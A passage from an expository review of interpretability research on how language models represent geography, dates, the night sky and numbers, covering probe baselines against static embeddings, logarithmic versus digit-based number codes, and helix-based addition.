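To test whether the probe builds its map from country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from its training data. The error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe put the held-out countries in roughly the right position relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They also pointed out that labels that cross national borders could give the same result. "Alpine" or "French-speaking" would help the probe place Switzerland even if it had never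 been trained on a Swiss town.

The model might also encode the latitude of cities in one direction and the latitude of lakes in another, with the probe adding the two. To check for this, the probe was tested on whole types of item left out of its training. The error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books, but didn't rise for historical figures, grouped by occupation. The probe still ranked the songs, films and books well, so its error there was mostly a constant offset for the type it hadn't seen.

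They also searched for single neurons whose activations track places or dates, as the probe's output does. A neuron in a feed-forward layer reads the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. Some neurons had directions close to the probe's, although they had not been trained on coordinates or dates. The activation of one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing that activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

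Neurons like these show that the model has features correlated with space and time, but they don't show that the features are coordinates. When the researchers switched off one "space neuron", the model's predictions worsened most on climate codes, in sentences about towns with a tropical savanna or monsoon climate. A neuron that responds to tropical climates will correlate reasonably well with latitude even if it doesn't encode latitude.

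### How far word associations go

Texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary, and so do texts about people who lived at the same time. Barenholtz measured how much of the probes' success this could explain by replacing Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and kept the same ridge regression and split between training and test items. The embeddings predicted year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the embedding, and places with the 0.50 to 0.59 mentioned earlier. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2 7B reached 0.78 for year of death and 0.87 for places.

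The similarity between the vectors of place names and those of ordinary words varies with longitude. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places are closer to "Purdue" and "Anaheim". None of these words specifies a position, but a regression can combine many such similarities into a rough map.

Two places with the same name get the same averaged word vector, and the vector for "Lincoln" mixes a president with several towns. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate vector for each Wikipedia article from the text surrounding links to it and from its connections to other articles. The results below cover only the places and people that have such a vector.

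| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
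| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come close to Llama-2's for dates. But Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors despite the similar R². This can happen if Pythia makes fewer moderate errors and more very large ones, because R² depends on squared error. The comparison also somewhat favors the article vectors, which are already matched to the right place or person, while a transformer has to identify the place or person from the name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of many of the labels.

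Most of the language models' advantage over static embeddings comes from their layers, not from combining the tokens of a name. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over all the tokens gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings.

These results are a baseline that a place or date probe has to beat. Barenholtz found that static vectors also recover much of the signal in published probes for pain and emotion.

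### Order within countries and centuries

Guessing that each place lies at the average position of places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century in which someone died gives nearly 1.00. R² barely reflects the order within these groups, so Barenholtz tested it by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left. A probe that picks up only group labels would score 0 on this test.

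Llama-2 7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. Barenholtz concludes that the model's advantage over static embeddings comes mostly from coarse sorting, such as putting places in the right country.

Those correlations look low, but a blurred map would also order nearby places badly. Suppose a probe reads a continuous scale, with errors that are equally large everywhere and have nothing to do with borders. If a share $w$ of the total variance lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is about

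$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 w}{R^2 w + 1 - R^2}}$$

For places, $w$ is about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. For year of death it is only 0.004, because a century is a small part of a range of nearly 2,800 years. The formula gives these values for Barenholtz's main comparison:

| Target | Vectors | R² | Expected from an even blur | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death | GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
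| Year of death | Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death | Llama-2 7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latitude | GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Latitude | Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Latitude | Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Longitude | Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The correlations for dates are what a blurred timeline would produce. Llama-2's median error across all the historical figures is 95 years, so it could hardly order people who died in the same century. The weak ordering within centuries is therefore not evidence against a timeline. It doesn't prove there is one either, because labels for eras that span the turn of a century, such as "Tudor" or "Baroque", would also produce a little order within centuries.

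For places, the correlations are clearly lower than they would be if the predictions were blurred evenly, so country membership affects the predictions beyond the effect of distance. The correlations are also well above zero, especially for Llama-2, which couldn't happen if the probe used only country labels.

The activations also contain more local geography than the main probe uses. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its global R² was about zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Using this local information would have barely improved the main probe's fit, because differences within countries make up only 3 or 4% of the variance it was trained to explain. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could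 predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so those vectors account for a minor part of the local ordering.

Regional labels could still account for much of the probes' accuracy. Modell found that the time and place data in Llama-2 7B lie on curved manifolds, and that many US states, and the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, are roughly linearly separated. A model with one feature for Ohio and another for Oregon can order American towns from east to west without a finer coordinate.

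### Leaving out whole continents

Barenholtz also repeated the held-out test with whole continents, holding out each of five in turn. Every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average position of the places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, its median longitude error there was about 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

A model with a perfect internal globe would also fail this test. On a globe, Mexico and western China are about equally far from Greenwich, on opposite sides. A linear probe trained only on the eastern side will treat distance from Greenwich as distance east, and will put Mexico in Asia. Failing the test shows that the activations don't contain longitude as a single straight axis that continues into regions the probe wasn't trained on, but they could still contain a map.

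For dates, Barenholtz split the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while every static embedding scored below zero. On the three middle periods, which have training data on both sides, Llama-2's median errors were 97 to 133 years, compared with 138 to 210 for the averaged word vectors. It was off by 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. The two language models interpolate across a gap of centuries better than the static vectors, which is some evidence for a timeline that goes beyond fixed word associations.

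The largest transformer Barenholtz tested was Llama-2 7B. Gurnee and Tegmark's results improved with model size, so a much larger model might order places better or still give good results when a continent is left out. Barenholtz also notes that averaging word vectors ignores word order, which probably understates how much word associations can predict. None of these comparisons tests whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

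### Why word associations can form a map

Word associations and a world map may be compatible explanations, although Barenholtz's comparison treats them as competing. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word associations alone can arrange words in a map-like pattern if the associations depend on distance in the right way.

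Word embedding models learn from how often two words appear together compared with how often they would by chance. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, that quantity is roughly

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Suppose that how often two places or two dates are mentioned together depends only on the distance or number of years between them. The principal components of their embeddings are then waves along the scale, with the slowest first. For years, the first component rises gradually from one end of the range to the other, and later ones go up and down more often. For places, the waves run across the map.

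A linear probe can add these waves to approximate a straight line, much as a Fourier series does. With $r$ components and a scale of $D$ dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$. Halving the error takes about twice as many components for dates ($D = 1$) and four times as many for places ($D = 2$). The first few waves are enough to put items in order, and the rest straighten the scale. That would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered the rank order from a few principal components but needed many more for a high R².

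Karkada and colleagues checked the predicted patterns for the 48 contiguous US states against word embeddings, a text embedding model and a language model, and found good agreement in all three. On this account, the same arrangement of vectors can be both a map and the result of learning only which words go together. Researchers still dispute how detailed the map is and what the model does with it.

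Networks can also learn a map without word associations to learn from. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) gave 5,075 real cities meaningless codes such as "c_1234" and trained small transformers on geometry questions about them, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained no coordinates, but linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks. In a network trained on all seven kinds of question, the first principal components showed a recognisable world map without any probe.

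The network couldn't use even that map equally well for every task. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on one kind of question about them at a time. Training on angles also let it answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances it could answer only distance questions. These networks were trained on questions that require geometry, and most ordinary text doesn't, so the results show what a transformer can learn rather than what a language model has learned.

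### Newer models

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used very few labels so that their probe would not learn geography from them. They took two pairs of places at opposite extremes, added the differences between their embeddings, and ranked other places along the resulting direction. With Google's text-embedding-004, which turns a text into one vector, the positions along this direction correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Four places are too few for a probe to learn where every country is, so most of the ordering must already be in the embeddings, though similarity of culture and language could still produce it.

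The same method worked less well for time. On news from May 2020 to October 2025, it ordered days well when they fell between the example dates, but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues interpret this as a local ordering that follows gradual changes in news topics, rather than a general time axis.

Dates written in a prompt are an easier case, because the model doesn't have to recall them. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to written dates in open models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They compared each model's probe R² with its accuracy on questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Across models, the two correlated at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but at only 0.10 in Hausa, where how the tokeniser split dates predicted accuracy better.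 The high correlations suggest that representing dates more linearly helps a model answer correctly, but better training might improve both without one causing the other.

Training on local descriptions can also improve how a model represents geography. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trains a model on the relative positions of nearby places. A nonlinear probe can then recover the absolute positions of places held out from the probe's training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after training to describe given locations. Nonlinear probes recover latitude and longitude more accurately after this training.

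### The night sky

The sky is a useful test because positions in it lie on a sphere, which leaves a different pattern in the activations than a flat chart does. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for that pattern in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it, such as "on star maps X lies beside".

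At each layer, they kept the top few principal components of the activations and used linear regression to predict each object's three-dimensional coordinates on a unit sphere from them. They tested each object with a regression fitted to all the others. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guessing would be off by about 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

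Eight components were enough for most of this, so the objection about labels applies less strongly to the sky result. Although a regression with thousands of inputs can assemble a sphere from 88 constellation labels, one with eight inputs can do so only if the model has already arranged the constellations in roughly the right way.

A flat star chart could still produce a similar result, since its coordinates correlate with those of a sphere. Astronomers' charts use declination, the equivalent of latitude, and right ascension, the equivalent of longitude, which runs from 0 to 360 degrees. Two neighbouring stars on either side of the zero line are at opposite edges of a flat chart but side by side on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this difference as a control. They measured the squared distance between every pair of objects in the top eight components and modelled it as a weighted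 sum of the squared distances along each coordinate of the two maps:

$$D_{ij} \approx \sum_{c} \beta_c \,(c_i - c_j)^2, \qquad c \in \{x,\, y,\, z,\, RA,\, Dec\}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between objects $i$ and $j$ in the activations, and $\beta_c$ is the weight of coordinate $c$. The coordinates of the sphere are $x$, $y$ and $z$, and those of the flat chart are $RA$ and $Dec$. The regression uses squared distances because they add up across independent coordinates. Declination is almost identical to $x$, so the regression can't separate those two, and only right ascension distinguishes the flat chart from the sphere. The weight of right ascension was zero or below, while $y$ and $z$ had clearly positive weights, so the arrangement is spherical, at least in the top components. An object's distance from the centre had no consistent relation to its real distance from Earth,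 so the arrangement isn't a three-dimensional map of space.

The sphere depends heavily on the prompt. With more general sentences, such as "the temperature of X is" or "X was named after", it disappeared from the top eight components and appeared only weakly in the top 32. Llama-2's map of the Earth, by contrast, didn't need a question about location. The prompts that reveal the sphere ask for a neighbouring object, so the activations may largely reflect which names the model is about to produce. Word associations could also produce a sphere if the names of two stars appear together more often the closer the stars are in the sky. Under Karkada and colleagues' argument, the patterns that vary most slowly should then dominate, and on a sphere those are $x$, $y$ and $z$. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how well this explanation fits, and a static-embedding baseline like Barenholtz's could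 test it.

When asked directly for coordinates, the reasoning models gave answers accurate to within 1 degree for most stars, galaxies and other objects with a definite position. Even gpt-oss-120b, the one model in which the sphere was barely detectable, did so for over 70% of them. The sphere is off by 12 degrees or more, so it can't be the only source of those answers.

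## Are numbers encoded by size, by logarithm or by digits?

Researchers still disagree about how models encode numbers, even those given in the prompt, which should be easier to read from a network than a city's latitude, which the model has to recall. If a model encodes size, equal differences between numbers give equal steps in its activations, so the activation for 375 lies midway between those for 374 and 376. If it encodes the logarithm, the order is the same but equal ratios give equal steps, so 375 is as far from 750 as 10 is from 20. If it encodes the digits 3, 7 and 5 separately, 375 is as close to 475 as it is to 376.

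The tokeniser affects what the model has to compute. Llama-2 and Mistral split 375 into three tokens, one per digit. Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, so the token itself doesn't indicate that 375 contains a 7.

### Reading the size

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper says that models encode numbers "linearly", which refers to the linear probe, not to the spacing of the numbers. The probe predicted the base-2 logarithm with a very high R², but fewer than half of its readings were within 1% of the true number. The number of digits alone would give an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers were spread evenly within each length. In the first layer of Llama-2 7B, the readings fell into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the actual values closely, and in late layers they became noisy again.

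To test whether the model uses this direction, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe on the model's own answer and added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + 2\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This raised the answer in up to 73% of four-digit additions in Mistral 7B, with the best result on layers 14 to 19. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction matters but not that the answer rose by the right amount.

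Another of their experiments favours encoding by digits. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at the token "6" with the one from the same position in 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. A probe at that position reads the value of the digits so far, which the swap changed from 56 to 99, but the addition used only the new second digit, 9.

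The precision of a size probe depends heavily on the text. Yuchi and colleagues read numbers from Mistral 7B with a median error of 2.3% in synthetic prompts, but 19% in scientific papers, where R² fell to 0.51. A probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Training on both gave an R² above 0.998, so the two notations share a direction, but a probe trained on only one mostly fails to find it.

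The models also gave wrong answers when the right ones could be decoded from their activations. Seven open models were right 50 to 70% of the time when asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, while classifier probes on their activations were right 93 to 99% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy to 91.6%, and adding the probe's loss to the training objective raised it to 94.8%, though one of the seven did slightly worse with the added loss.

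Some single neurons appear to respond to a number's size however it is written. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows two in Llama-3.1-8B, one whose activation changes steadily with the number and one whose activation peaks near 18. Their responses to numerals and to the matching words, such as "17" and "seventeen", correlate at 0.96. These are two illustrative examples, so we can't tell from them how common such neurons are.

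### Logarithmic spacing

A probe trained to output logarithms can't show whether the network itself spaces numbers logarithmically. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses principal component analysis, which doesn't take the numbers' values as input. The hypothesis of logarithmic spacing came from psychological research, which found that young children and adults with little schooling tend to place numbers on a line logarithmically, leaving more room for small ones.

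They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, projected the activations onto the first principal component, and averaged each group. They then fitted the gap between group $i$ and the next as $\alpha\beta^i$. If the model spaces numbers by size, each gap should be ten times the one before, so $\beta = 10$. If it spaces them by logarithm, the gaps should be equal, so $\beta = 1$. Across six models, $\beta$ ranged from 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B to 1.33 for a small Llama 3.2, far closer to the logarithmic prediction than to the linear one. The value for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.14, means little, because the component barely kept the numbers in order (a Spearman correlation of 0.41, against at least 0.93 for the others).

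Numbers around successive powers of ten also differ in length, so AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis on random strings of letters with matching numbers of tokens. In Pythia and Mistral, the first component ordered the strings with a correlation of 0.89, and $\beta$ was 0.53 and 0.60. Length alone can therefore produce most of the pattern in those two models. But the component explained about twice as much of the variance for numbers as for letters, so length probably doesn't account for all of it.

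With a supervised method that is given the numbers' values, $\beta$ rose in every model, to between 1.15 and 14.87. How compressed the same activations look depends on whether the method can search for a direction that fits the raw values.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between activations instead of fitting a direction. Weber's law, from nineteenth-century psychology, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed share of the amount, so someone who can just tell 10 from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. Logarithmic spacing would produce this, because equal ratios are then equally far apart. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences each, averaged the activations for each number, and tested two formulas for the distance between every pair:

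$$d = a + b\,\lvert \log n_1 - \log n_2 \rvert \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = a + b\,\lvert n_1 - n_2 \rvert$$

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one at all 16 upper layers of both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the layers chosen in advance for the main test. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear formula. The length of the numbers is a weaker objection here than in AlQuabeh and colleagues' test, because Llama 3 has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers, and the number of digits on its own explained only 8 to 15% of the variation, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm.

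AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing. Zhu and colleagues found linear encoding, but their probes predicted logarithms, so the two findings hardly conflict. Cacioli's paper nevertheless presents its result as settling a dispute between them.

The choice of numbers limits what the distances can show about digits. Above 10, every number in the set except 15 ends in zero, so a code for the last digit would give nearly all of them the same value and hardly affect the distances between them. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if the simple formulas fitted badly, which they never did.

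Durations (one second to a year) and distances (one metre to 1,000 kilometres) also fitted logarithmic spacing better than linear spacing. Those results are harder to interpret because the prompts mixed units. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a model that represented only the unit would produce much of the pattern. The activations for equal amounts in different units were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Both models did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger, perhaps because they couldn't convert the units. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with a single unit but didn't.

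With plain quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama behaved roughly as Weber's law predicts. Its accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimates that Llama needs a difference of about 20%, which is within the human range. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 4% to 36%. Mistral's answers depended more on the difference than on the ratio, and it guessed even when both numbers were in ordinary digits.

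Cacioli also steered the models along a direction fitted to the logarithm. At layer 5 of Llama, this shifted the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift was only 1.2 times as large as for random directions. Cacioli reports this shift as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another. The contrast between layers is less clear in Mistral, where the late shift was only 0.001 but still 2.3 times as large as for a random direction.

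These effects are small. The probe fitted perfectly at every layer, but with 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, many other directions would have too, so the model may not use the one Cacioli steered along. Late layers could also use size in a way that steering along a single direction doesn't affect.

### One circle per digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If a model added numbers by size, with some noise, most of its wrong answers would be close to the correct sum.

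They trained a circular probe for each digit. The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, and its target is a point on a circle on which the ten digits are 36 degrees apart:

$$P h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the digit. To read it back, one takes the angle of the point $Ph$ and divides by 36 degrees. Suppose the three probes return these points for 375:

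| Digit | Ideal point | Probe output | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−0.25, 0.90) | 105.5° | 2.93 | 3 |
| Tens | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.40, −0.85) | 244.8° | 6.80 | 7 |
| Units | (−1, 0) | (−0.95, 0.10) | 174.0° | 4.83 | 5 |

Each angle can be wrong by up to 18 degrees before the digit changes.

On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. This comparison favours the digit probes, because neighbouring numbers on a circle of 2,000 are only 0.18 degrees apart. An error of 10 degrees would leave a digit correct but put the whole number off by 56. Comparing base 10 with bases 9 and 11 is fairer, because they need about the same precision.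 Accuracy in most other bases was no higher than 20%.

Levy and Geva then changed digits inside Llama. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle. A 7 in the tens place becomes a 2, so the model should answer 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units, and came close in about half. When Levy and Geva adapted Zhu and colleagues' linear steering to aim at a particular number, it produced that number less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but most flips did not produce the exact number intended, so the model must also get the number from somewhere else. Levy and Geva suggest a second representation, or information that had already moved to other tokens before layer 3.

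### Sine waves

The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues doesn't read digits separately. It gives every integer from 0 to 999 a score and picks the highest. A version from their follow-up, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, is easier to write out:

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j (W h)_j \; a_j \sin(f_j n + \phi_j)$$

$W$ reduces the activation to about a hundred numbers. Each is paired with a wave over the integers, and training sets the wave's height $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and starting point $\phi_j$. The original probe instead uses fixed waves and learns how to mix them.

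A version with only three periods can be worked out by hand. If the activation encodes 375 perfectly, the waves of period $T$ contribute $\cos(2\pi(n-375)/T)$ to the score of $n$.

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 376 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 385 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 475 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
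| 380 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The next-highest scores go to the numbers that differ by one in a single digit, and 475 scores far higher than 380. A little noise would produce the kind of errors Levy and Geva saw in Llama's sums.

Smooth waves and digit circles are hard to tell apart. On a wave of period 100, the numbers from 370 to 379 fall at angles from 252 to 284.4 degrees, all within 16.2 degrees of the midpoint. A circular probe picks the right digit whenever the angle is off by less than 18 degrees, so with a slight rotation it could read the tens digit from the smooth wave, and its success doesn't show that the network has separated the digits.

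Kadlčík and colleagues tested input embeddings from Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The sinusoidal probe was almost always near-perfect and more accurate than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. When they shuffled which embedding belonged to which number, accuracy fell to zero, so the probe can't impose a pattern that isn't there.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings have little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. So a model can add accurately without sinusoidal embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues later described the pattern as almost perfectly universal, but they left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

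Their follow-up probed layers beyond the embeddings, using numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most combinations of model and layer, and lowest in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others. Probes trained on ordinary text could read numbers in arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts failed on ordinary text. When a number was split into several tokens, the probe could also read the second-to-last piece from the last token, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly beyond three tokens.

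Both teams also tested whether changing a model's internal representation of numbers changes its answers. In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the waves, and errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong and moved the activation towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The result shows that the model's output depends on the pattern, though the method can't make a model better at division because the experimenters had to supply the right answer.

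### A line and circles together

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size with periodic codes in a single formula. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix $C$ times nine quantities:

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

With one period, the formula describes a helix, a curve that winds around as it advances. With four, the point representing the number goes round four circles as it moves along one shared line. The formula covers numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the first principal component changes almost linearly with the number over that range, then jumps at 100.

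They tested the fit by patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the one the formula predicts for the right number. The table shows how much this raised GPT-J's score for the correct answer, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the right number's real activation. The other columns show the same measure for the circles without the line, a polynomial (which treats the number purely as a size), and nine principal components.

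| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, and nearly all of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect. For division and multiplication, the polynomial does as well or nearly as well as the helix, and principal components do better than either, so GPT-J must be using something for these operations that the formula leaves out.

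Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add 23 and 45 on the circle of period 10, the model would add 108 degrees (for 3) to 180 (for 5) and get 288, the angle for 8. On the circle of period 100, 82.8 and 162 degrees add up to 244.8, the angle for 68. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models they studied add this way. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

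In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same code for calculations with months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary addition. Asked what month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers trained probes to read the sines and cosines of the answers to ordinary additions, then used the probes to set a different sum while the model worked on questions about months, weekdays or hours. The model's answers changed to match the new sum, although the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its natural strength. When they copied the activation from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered 14, and sometimes 114. The copied activation may have lacked a hundreds digit, since sums about months never need one.

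In longer additions, the activations also reflect carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps activations from Qwen3-4B as it adds three ten-digit numbers. The activations cluster by digit, and those with the same column total before carrying form threads between neighbouring clusters. The map was made with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to a picture and can distort distances, so it is better evidence for the grouping than for the exact shape.

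In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the shapes more strictly on the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. At the equals sign in additions and multiplications, they fitted several shapes to 108 properties of each problem, such as its digits, carries and partial products. A ribbon or a torus fitted best in all 338 comparisons with a clear winner. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus combines two circles. The plain helix they tested had only one period, so the result refines Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula more than it contradicts it.

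They also tested whether each shape came from the property being probed or from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the final digit might be reading the 21 instead. They removed the directions of such related properties and fitted the shapes again. By this test, 81% of the shapes came from a related property. Only 46 of 1,330 cases were decodable, had a well-supported shape of their own and affected the answer, partly because the thresholds were strict at every step. Shapes that came from a related property still affected the answer about as often as the others did (42% and 41%).

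### Why the same periods keep appearing

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why number embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They measured how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period and found the same peaks in transformers, other architectures and static word embeddings. The peaks also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

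A peak therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about digits. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period 10 is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read the last digit. The peak depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. Suppose a model places each number on a line at $Ar + Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest of the number. The averages for consecutive digits are $A$ apart whatever $B$ is, so the peak stays. But if $B$ is large, numbers with different last digits mix too much along the line for a linear classifier to separate them.

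This happened in practice with several networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer did, but a classifier reading the last digit from the LSTM did no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect.

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to see what readable digits depend on:

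| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| One number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks survived every change. Readable digits came both from the words around a number and from the other numbers near it.

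Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same code. Transformers trained only on nine-digit additions always developed representations from which the last digit could be read. Numbers in those sums span several three-digit tokens, so the model has to compute each token's sum and keep only its last three digits, which is modular arithmetic. With three-digit sums, where every number is one token, the outcome varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. Training in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15, so the periods come from the way we write numbers.

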